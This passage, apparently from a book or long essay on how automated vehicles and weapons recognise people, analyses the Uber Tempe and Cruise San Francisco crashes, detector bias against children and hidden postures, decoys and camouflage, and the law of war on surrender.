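At 1.5 seconds before impact, the program planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency, but it withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

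The car detected her early enough to stop. When the radar first registered her, she was about 110 metres away and the car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needed 19.8² / (2 × 7), or about 28 metres, to stop.

The 28-metre figure is for full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited the rate of increase in braking to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. That raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres. The program could therefore have started braking as late as a little over 2 seconds before impact and still stopped the car within its own limits. At that moment it classified her as a bicycle staying in the next lane.

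### How the labels lost her path

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a label could give an object a goal, which the program combined with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane generally had the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the program treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the program stopped using its earlier positions.

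The program's design turned errors in classification into errors in tracking and prediction. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, which a few successive positions would have shown. But each time the program changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the program used the goal it assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

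The program also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, says that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB comes close to saying this in one passage, which links the missing label to the missing crosswalk, but its analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians and failed only to assign them the goal of crossing there. On that account, a correct label alone would not have ensured a correct prediction, but keeping that label would have made one possible.

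The labels "bicycle" and "vehicle" were also reasons for the car to slow down, because a bicycle on a road usually has a person on it or beside it, and a vehicle usually has one inside. The stopping rule depends on the probability that a person will be in the car's path, whatever the object's label. Suppose the program had given an object with unstable labels a 1 per cent chance of being a person and a 10 per cent chance of crossing. The combined probability, 0.001, would have been ten times the forklift's threshold. The program instead predicted the object's path from its current label, even though that label had just changed.

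### One second without braking

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking beyond the limits. During that second the program checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The NTSB reports that Uber introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. According to the NTSB, the system alerted the operator only when the second was over, though IEEE Spectrum reported that it did so during the delay.

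Uber had some reason to worry about braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed a needless stop, so the figure does not show that false alarms caused them.

The delay was still a poor answer to that worry. It applied to the emergencies that left the least time, and the car covered almost 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the program would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the force of the impact.

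By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits. Immediate braking with the slow build-up would have cut the speed at impact only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph, and Herzberg would have had slightly longer to get clear. The delay therefore did less harm than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it.

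The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off when Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

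### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the classification errors, as the probable cause of the crash. She failed to monitor them because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her last long glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

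The board listed three contributing causes at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing causes.

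These findings are compatible with a serious failure of recognition. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make errors, so it asked what Uber had done to keep them from killing someone. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the system would fail to classify a pedestrian or predict her path.

The stopping rule connects the two failures. If an alert operator would prevent 99 of every 100 collisions that the program failed to avoid, the expected harm from a miss falls to a hundredth, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01. A design that withholds braking for a second relies on this backup. Once the operator stops watching, the expected harm returns to its full level, but the program keeps using the higher threshold. The research the NTSB reviewed suggests that operators will often stop watching, because the more rarely automation fails,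 the worse people monitor it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after changing both the program and the way it ran its tests:

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| A new label cut an object off from its earlier positions | The program keeps all earlier positions |
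| Pedestrians away from crosswalks have no goal | The program can assign them the goal of crossing |
| The program withholds emergency braking for one second | It brakes without the delay |
| No hard braking if the collision is unavoidable | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Braking builds up at no more than 5 m/s³ | At no more than 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and braking are off | Both stay on |
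| One operator, at up to 45 mph | Two operators, at up to 25 mph |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, the program labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The test shows that the data were good enough for a better program to recognise her in time. It is weaker evidence that the new program would recognise other people, because Uber's engineers knew the case before the test.

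Uber also told the investigators that removing the delay did not increase false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, so it can wait until an object is closer and easier to identify. At 45 mph it has to decide from about three times as far away, and the tests on the Pittsburgh loop could not measure how many false alarms that would produce.

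## People whom detectors miss

Better software, like Uber's revised program, can prevent some misses, but detectors still miss some groups more often than others. A detector that finds 95 per cent of adults in street images may find only 75 per cent of children.

Even if a detector missed everyone equally often, people less able to get out of the way would be at greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that when a car fails to brake, an adult on foot gets clear nine times in ten and an unconscious person never does. If the car's program missed both equally often, the car would hit the unconscious person ten times as often. Small children, wheelchair users and people who have just fallen depend more than others on the machine to stop, and they also look unlike the standing adults who appear in most street images.

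### Why training neglects rare cases

A neural network learns to detect people by adjusting itself to reduce its total error on the training images. Suppose those images show 100,000 people, 100 of them in wheelchairs, and the network misses every wheelchair user and 10 per cent of everybody else. Learning to find all the wheelchair users would remove 100 errors, about as many as lowering the miss rate for everybody else from 10 to 9.9 per cent. Real training uses a finer measure of error than a count of misses, but the effect is similar, and the common cases offer far more opportunities to reduce the error.

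Developers can collect more images of a rare group or give errors on that group more weight during training. To do either, they need to know which group the detector is failing, and they can't tell that from an overall miss rate. In this example, the wheelchair users contribute only 0.1 percentage points to an overall miss rate of about 10 per cent.

People can be hard to detect because they are rare in the training images, but also because they take up few pixels, have little contrast with their background or stand behind something. More training images can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

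### Children, skin tone and darkness

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled people's apparent age and gender. The study included only people at least 50 pixels high with little or nothing in front of them, so the results leave out the hardest cases. A detector was counted as finding a person if the area shared by its box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

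| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The two most accurate detectors missed the fewest children, but still missed them about five times as often as they missed adults. For the average detector, children were missed nearly twice as often as adults. A manufacturer that switched to a more accurate detector would therefore protect children better, but would not close the gap between children and adults.

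Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because both the children and the people whom the detectors missed tended to have small boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall is as many pixels tall at 22 metres as an adult of 1.75 metres is at 35. The car therefore has to come 13 metres closer to get an equally large image of the child, which takes about a second at 50 kilometres an hour. Size may not explain the whole gap, since children made up only 3 per cent of the people with age labels and may be just as rare in training data. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would separate the two causes.

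At night, the average miss rate rose to 38 per cent for adults and 63 per cent for children, although the night images contained only about 70 children. By day the detectors missed 17 per cent of both men and women, but at night they missed 33 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women.

The study's result for skin tone changed between versions. In the first version, posted in August 2023 under another title, detectors were 7.5 percentage points less accurate for people with dark skin. In the current version, the average difference is 0.4 points in the other direction, which is not statistically significant. But three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with light skin 2 to 4 points more often, while the four built for pedestrians showed no significant difference. All of these figures come from one American dataset in which 789 people were labelled "dark skin".

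Earlier research supports the finding on age more clearly than the one on skin tone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2019. In one, older detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The other found lower precision for people with darker skin. Deployers should therefore assume that a detector misses children more often than it misses adults until a test shows otherwise, and should measure how skin tone affects their detector, especially in poor light.

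### Side views and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture, using images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset recorded the positions of 17 joints on each pedestrian, which of them were hidden, and which way the body faced. Software used the joint positions to work out whether the person's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. The team then ran eight detectors, five built for pedestrians and three versions of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12.

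| Comparison | Average increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms straight, compared with an elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 points |
| A joint of the legs or hips hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points |
| A joint of the arms or shoulders hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points |
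| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points |

The average miss rate was 22 per cent, so hidden legs matter a great deal. A parked car hides the legs of anyone who steps out from behind it, but a driver would still recognise the head and shoulders above the bonnet. The side view also matters because a person crossing in front of a car usually has their side to it. The gaps hardly changed when the team left out pedestrians less than 110 pixels high, so small images do not explain them.

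Rarity does not explain all of these misses either. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed those pedestrians more often than the ones with a bent elbow. An arm held away from the body may give a more distinctive outline.

These detectors had drawn boxes around many of the people they missed, but with low confidence scores. The results above count only boxes with a score of at least 0.25. At that threshold, the smaller version of YOLOv12 missed 20 per cent of pedestrians, but only 6 per cent with no threshold. A stopping rule that brakes at low probabilities could use the low-scoring boxes, though the study does not count how many of them contained nobody.

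Extra training on pedestrian images narrowed this detector's gap for a hidden left ankle from 33 points to 21, but raised its overall miss rate at the same threshold from 20 to 23 per cent. A developer who checked only the overall miss rate might have rejected the fairer version.

### Wheelchair users and people lying down

Neither study gives separate results for wheelchair users or people on the ground, and street datasets contain few of either. If one pedestrian in 1,000 used a wheelchair, even the sample of 194,909 would include only about 195 wheelchair users, enough to measure a miss rate of 20 per cent to within about 6 percentage points. The posture results are a poor substitute. Bent knees made detection more likely, but most of the people with bent knees were walking, and a seated person's knees may be hidden by a bag or a blanket.

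Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing learned models meant to guide automated vehicles through junctions. She simulated an encounter with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. Every model drove on and hit the friend. The developers said the models had not yet learned enough about people in wheelchairs and trained them on more examples. When Treviranus repeated the test, the models hit her friend again, with greater confidence.

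Treviranus presumed that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted that her friend would travel in the direction she was facing. If so, the extra images improved classification but made prediction worse. Suppose a wheelchair moves backwards at 1 metre per second and the program predicts the same speed forwards. After two seconds the prediction is wrong by 4 metres, more than the width of most traffic lanes. Extrapolating from the wheelchair's last few positions could avoid this error, as it could have for the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe.

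Her account is an anecdote about unnamed models, so it does not show how often such errors happen, but it illustrates how adding data about a group can fail the group's least typical members.

A detector's design can prevent it from correctly detecting a person lying in the road, however well it is trained. Some pedestrian datasets mark every walking or standing person with an upright box whose width is 0.41 times its height. Suppose a detector can draw only boxes of that shape. Seen from the side, a person on the ground might fill a space 1.7 metres wide and 0.4 metres high. The overlap between that space and the detector's best box would be only about 18 per cent of the total area they cover. The usual test requires more than 50 per cent, so this would count as a miss. A car could still brake for the badly fitting box, or for an unidentified obstacle, so a designer should check how the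 rest of the program responds to each.

### Reflective clothing

Clothes meant to make a person easier to see can also make them harder for a machine to detect. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 kilometres an hour in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints.

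The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. With dipped headlights, the results without street lighting and with the federally recommended 20 lux were:

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
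| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strips help human drivers, who quickly recognise the pattern of moving joints as a person walking. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the mannequin when it wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that these systems may have detected separate bright pieces when they needed a complete human outline to recognise a person. The Subaru hit the mannequin only once in 53 runs, so the failure was not inevitable with 2023 technology.

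The trials included at most three runs for each combination of car, clothing, lighting and crossing direction, and the strips were on black cloth. Real workwear usually has them on fluorescent yellow or orange. The American Automobile Association tested such clothing with four newer cars, a Honda, a Toyota, a Chevrolet and a Tesla. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that fluorescent shirts and trousers with reflective bands did not worsen the systems' performance by day and sometimes improved it. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

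AAA also found clear progress at night, when the cars avoided a mannequin in ordinary clothes in 60 per cent of runs, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. Tow-truck drivers and others who help at the roadside are among the people who most need further improvement. On average, vehicles struck and killed 23 of them a year in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. That figure covers all vehicles and all hours, so it does not show how many deaths a better detector would have prevented.

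The drivers of all these cars remain responsible for braking and may still stop when the system misses a person in a reflective jacket. A driverless car with the same weakness would lack that backup.

### How a robotaxi lost a woman it had recognised

The collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a different kind of miss, because the program had recognised the woman correctly for more than half a minute. The car was an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined that analysis with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct to reconstruct the sequence of events.

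At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman was crossing on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
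|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the car's lane and soon stops in the next one | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 before | The program loses track of her, then finds her only intermittently | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
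| 0.25 before | The program brakes and steers because something occupies the lane | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car's bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The car begins to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The program last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It then braked for an unidentified object, as a rule to treat such objects as human would require, but it began so late that the car slowed by only half a mile an hour.

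After the impact, the program chose between an emergency stop and pulling over based on the estimated place and severity of the collision. It estimated the place from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The program estimated that she was beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was designed to pull over.

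The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. Its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the program rejected the position and moved the car to find another. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The program briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

She was resisting the car's movement, and one of its wheels began to slip. The program classified the difference in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

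### Recognition and position

Exponent found that the loss of the label "pedestrian" did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, whether or not the program had identified it. This default worked as designed, but the car still drove on with the woman underneath because the program had placed her beside it. A perfect classifier would therefore have led to the same decision to pull over if the position error had remained.

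It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the program had reacted to the Nissan's impact. By Exponent's own calculation, however, the car would have stopped in time if the program had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact. That moment was more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is enough time for a computer to react. Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while she was walking through its lane, which it did because the program predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

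Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which paid for the work and removed parts of the published text. Koopman had to use the same documents and advises readers to assume they present the company as favourably as possible. The two accounts agree closely on the dragging itself. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

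### Keeping a person in the program's records

Koopman argues that a program should not stop tracking a pedestrian whom a vehicle has just hit a few feet away. The woman hit in the Cruise crash had to be nearby, even if no sensor was detecting her reliably. A program can account for this by keeping a person's last known position and marking the area they could have reached since. The Nissan struck the woman at 21.7 miles an hour, or 9.7 metres per second. If she could have moved at up to that speed, she was within about 10 metres of her last known position one second after the program lost her. The lane ahead of the Cruise car lay inside that area.

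The program should mark any space its sensors can't see as possibly occupied until a sensor finds it empty, as FreeMove did in a factory. This matters most underneath a vehicle, where few sensors point. A person who disappears in front of the bumper may be under the car, and failing to detect them again is no evidence that they have left.

Applying the method to everybody on a busy street would stop traffic, because people constantly walk out of sight behind buses and into shops. In ordinary traffic, a designer can limit the method by letting the area where an unseen person could be grow at walking speed, and by removing the person from the machine's record once they have had a clear route away. Neither change is safe after a collision, because someone who has just been under a wheel may be unable to move and may show no detectable life signs.

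Waiting after a collision also has little downside. Cruise's car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. Remote staff are an imperfect safeguard. Cruise first rated the event internally as a "minor collision", a description from its remote assistance centre.

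In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that keeps the car stationary after a collision like this one instead of letting it pull over. The remedy is sensible because it doesn't depend on recognising the person. The car would stay where it was even if the program again misjudged her position relative to the bumper. The change would not have prevented the first impact, and the car could still be standing on somebody. Only people at the scene can resolve that, so the car or its operator also has to call for help. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise contacted the emergency services, though a bystander did.

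Regulators struggled to learn what the program had missed. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but staff did not mention it in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. When a driverless car has no passengers, the company's records may be the only complete account of what the program detected, so a regulator needs the right to see them.

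### Crash records and the people they average out

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that a double-parked car had hidden the child, who ran out from behind it, and that the taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before contact. Using its model of an attentive human driver, the company estimated that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The child had minor injuries.

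If Waymo's account is right, the detector picked up the child as soon as the child came into view. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into the broader question of whether the car had taken enough care near a school at drop-off time. This question concerns people whom no sensor has detected yet. Children near a school are likely enough to run out from behind parked vehicles that a car can slow down when it detects the vehicles, as a careful driver would, even if it has not detected a child.

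Waymo's overall record looks good. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash rates of human drivers in the same cities, and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. Modest errors in the human figures could not account for so large a difference. Still, the company's own staff did the analysis, and they had to estimate how many injuries caused by human drivers were never reported to the police. The result also applies to Waymo's cars on the streets where they ran, and is little evidence of how well another company's detector works.

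An average of this kind can hide harm to a small group. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them a wheelchair user (again, the figures are invented). Over the same distance, driverless cars injure 90 per cent fewer of the other pedestrians but three times as many wheelchair users. The total falls by 87 per cent, from 100 to about 13, even though injuries to wheelchair users rise from one to three. That rise could also be chance, so even a company that published its results by group would need many more miles to establish that its cars were more dangerous to wheelchair users.

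Cruise's chief executive relied on an average when he kept the fleet on the road after the October collision. He called the collision an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Both claims may have been true, but he could not tell from them whether the next car to hit someone would pull over with the person underneath.

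## Decoys, disguises and surrender

Unlike the people in those accidents, some people cause recognition errors on purpose. They sometimes set up a decoy, an object or image made to be mistaken for a person, to cause a false alarm, or wear camouflage to cause a miss. A soldier who surrenders, however, needs the machine to recognise them both as a human being and as someone who has stopped fighting.

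Suppose a guard robot encounters 100 decoys, 100 people in camouflage and 100 people surrendering (the figures are invented). The table shows the results at two thresholds for treating something as human.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys it takes for people | 60 | 95 |
| Camouflaged people it misses | 70 | 20 |
| Surrendering people it misses | 5 | 0 |
| Surrendering people it recognises as surrendering | 0 | 0 |

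At the lower threshold, the machine labels more of the camouflaged people as human, but also more of the decoys. Lowering the threshold does little to help the people surrendering, because the score measures only how much something looks like a person. A forklift stops for whatever it labels human, but a weapon built to attack people may fire at it. At the lower threshold, such a weapon could fire at all 100 of the people surrendering. It would need to judge surrender separately, with its own threshold.

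If pranksters put cardboard figures in a warehouse, a human shape there is less likely to be a person. But the forklift's threshold was about 1 in 10,000, so decoys would have to outnumber people by about 10,000 to one before it could ignore a human shape. The lorry on the motorway should brake hard only if the probability that the shape is a person is above about 0.1, so with more than nine decoys for each person, it should slow down but not make an emergency stop.

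### Projected pedestrians and printed patterns

Researchers have caused both errors in civilian systems. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed that a commercial driver-assistance system could mistake a projected image of a person for a real pedestrian. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people from a detector by having them carry a printed pattern in front of their bodies.

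These results show that a network's proxies can differ from anything a person would use, since a human guard would not overlook somebody for carrying a colourful square of cardboard. They don't show how a car or camera sold today would respond. The Belgian team fitted its pattern to YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, and a pattern made for one network may not work on another.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a more recent test of commercial cars, found that attacks from the academic literature could work every time against a particular function of a particular car, but that most did much worse across the commercial systems overall. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to fool the detector throughout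 the car's approach, while a brief success may be enough to make the car register a false sign.

The same would apply to a car that kept pedestrians in its records, as Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. Camouflage would be less likely to fool the car and decoys more likely to, which is usually a good trade-off for a civilian machine.

### Cross-checking one sensor against another

A projected figure has no depth, so a lidar can expose it by measuring the flat road or wall it falls on. The same check works for a picture that hides an obstacle. In a March 2025 video, the American engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla went through the wall, while a car with lidar stopped. The test was a stunt with a few runs, the lidar's maker had supplied the second car, and Autopilot was not Tesla's most advanced software,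 but it shows how a second kind of sensor can help when an image is designed to fool a camera.

How much it helps depends on what the program does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a decoy fools the camera half the time and the lidar 2 per cent of the time, while the camera misses a disguised person 30 per cent of the time and the lidar 10 per cent. If the errors are independent (and the figures, again, invented), the designer can choose between these results:

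| The machine treats something as human if | Decoys that succeed | Disguised people it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor registers a person | 51% | 3% |
| Both sensors register a person | 1% | 37% |

Requiring both the camera and lidar to detect a person stops nearly all decoys from fooling the car, but it misses more disguised people than the camera would alone, because a disguise only has to fool one of the two sensors. A designer who adds lidar to stop pranks could therefore make the car more dangerous to pedestrians. For most vehicles, it is safer to slow down when either sensor detects a person and brake hardest only when the evidence is stronger.

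Lidar is also open to attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, used false laser signals to remove objects from the measurements of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. A program can limit the damage by treating a sudden loss of data as unknown space, as FreeMove did, and slowing the car. An attacker could then still make the car stop, but would find it harder to make it hit someone.

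### Marines under a cardboard box

The best-known test of disguise against a military detector needed no special equipment. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the account of Phil Root, a DARPA official. Engineers spent several days improving a system for detecting people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. They then challenged the Marines to approach and touch the system undetected.

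All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed a somersaulting man, or a box or tree crossing open ground. The detector had apparently learned to recognise people by what a walking Marine looks like, so it missed Marines who didn't look like that.

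Scharre's account is second-hand and doesn't give the system's settings or scores. It is poor evidence about today's detectors, but it illustrates a weakness in how developers test them. The Marines who helped improve the system had no reason to hide, so even a perfect score in those first days would not have measured how well it detected people who did.

A forklift following the "default to human" rule would have stopped for the box without identifying anyone inside, because the box was moving and large enough to hold a person. A weapon that attacks people can't adopt the rule in the same way, because treating every suspicious box as a person could lead it to fire at boxes.

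Armies have long used artificial people to draw fire or attention. In the First World War, British troops raised papier-mâché heads above their trenches so that German snipers would shoot and reveal their own positions. On the night before the Normandy landings in June 1944, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of dummy parachutists, later nicknamed Ruperts, to divert German troops from the real landings. These decoys had to fool human observers, often at a distance or in the dark. Opponents of an automatic weapon have another reason to use decoys, since a cheap mannequin may use up an expensive missile.

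Teaching a machine to ignore mannequins can endanger real people. A rescue robot that learned on a battlefield that most motionless figures were dummies might pass over someone unconscious. A weapon that ignored motionless figures could instead spare some of the wounded, as well as waste less ammunition.

The law of war permits most of this trickery. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses. It also forbids perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after pretending to surrender or to be wounded. Soldiers who had often met false surrenders would have reason to distrust real ones, and a machine trained on the same encounters would be more likely to classify a real surrender as false.

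### Whom a weapon may not attack

Once a weapon has recognised a human being, it still has to determine whether the law protects that person from attack. Soldiers are generally lawful targets and civilians are not, but a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and medical personnel keep theirs although they may wear a uniform. A person's status can also change in seconds. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is hors de combat, which is French for "out of the fight", on any of three grounds:

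| Ground for protection | What a machine would have to judge | What may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The person is in the enemy's power | Whether somebody already controls them | Two soldiers walking together |
| The person clearly expresses an intention to surrender | What a gesture, a flag or a dropped weapon means | Waving, or changing weapons |
| Unconsciousness, wounds or sickness leave the person unable to defend themselves | Whether someone lying still could fight | A sniper lying in wait |

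The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A sleeping soldier is generally still a lawful target, so even a sensor that could reliably detect unconsciousness would have to identify its cause.

Article 41 protects a person who is "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. The words "should be recognized" cover a case that the First Law does not, because in practice the First Law protects only those the program labels human. An army therefore cannot excuse an attack merely by showing that its software failed to label a soldier as surrendering.

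It makes more sense to interpret "in the circumstances" by asking what the people who chose and launched the weapon should have foreseen than by asking what the machine could detect. If a machine's poor camera counted as one of the circumstances, a cheaper camera would reduce the number of people it "should" recognise. The first reading also fits a principle in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts discussing these weapons in Geneva (GGE on LAWS), that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and none on machines.

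Article 50(1) of the protocol requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Like default to human, this rule resolves uncertainty in favour of protection. However, a safety scanner applying default to human may be unsure whether an object is a person at all, while an attacker applying Article 50(1) may be certain that someone is a person and still be unsure whether they are a civilian.

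The legal presumption is also less strict than the stopping rule, at least as some states read it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a man carrying a long object is a civilian. The forklift would stop for a probability a thousand times smaller, but Article 50(1) sets no threshold for doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Defense Department revised its law of war manual in 2023 to instruct attackers to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

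A weapon that followed only Article 50(1) could still kill a soldier who had raised his hands to surrender. The article presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but the soldier is plainly not a civilian. A designer also has to apply Article 41, which prohibits attacks on people who are surrendering, even when the machine has correctly identified them as enemy soldiers.

### Sparrow's argument about surrender

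The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow examined that requirement in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which an armed robot orders a man to drop his gun, fails to register that he has dropped it, and kills him.

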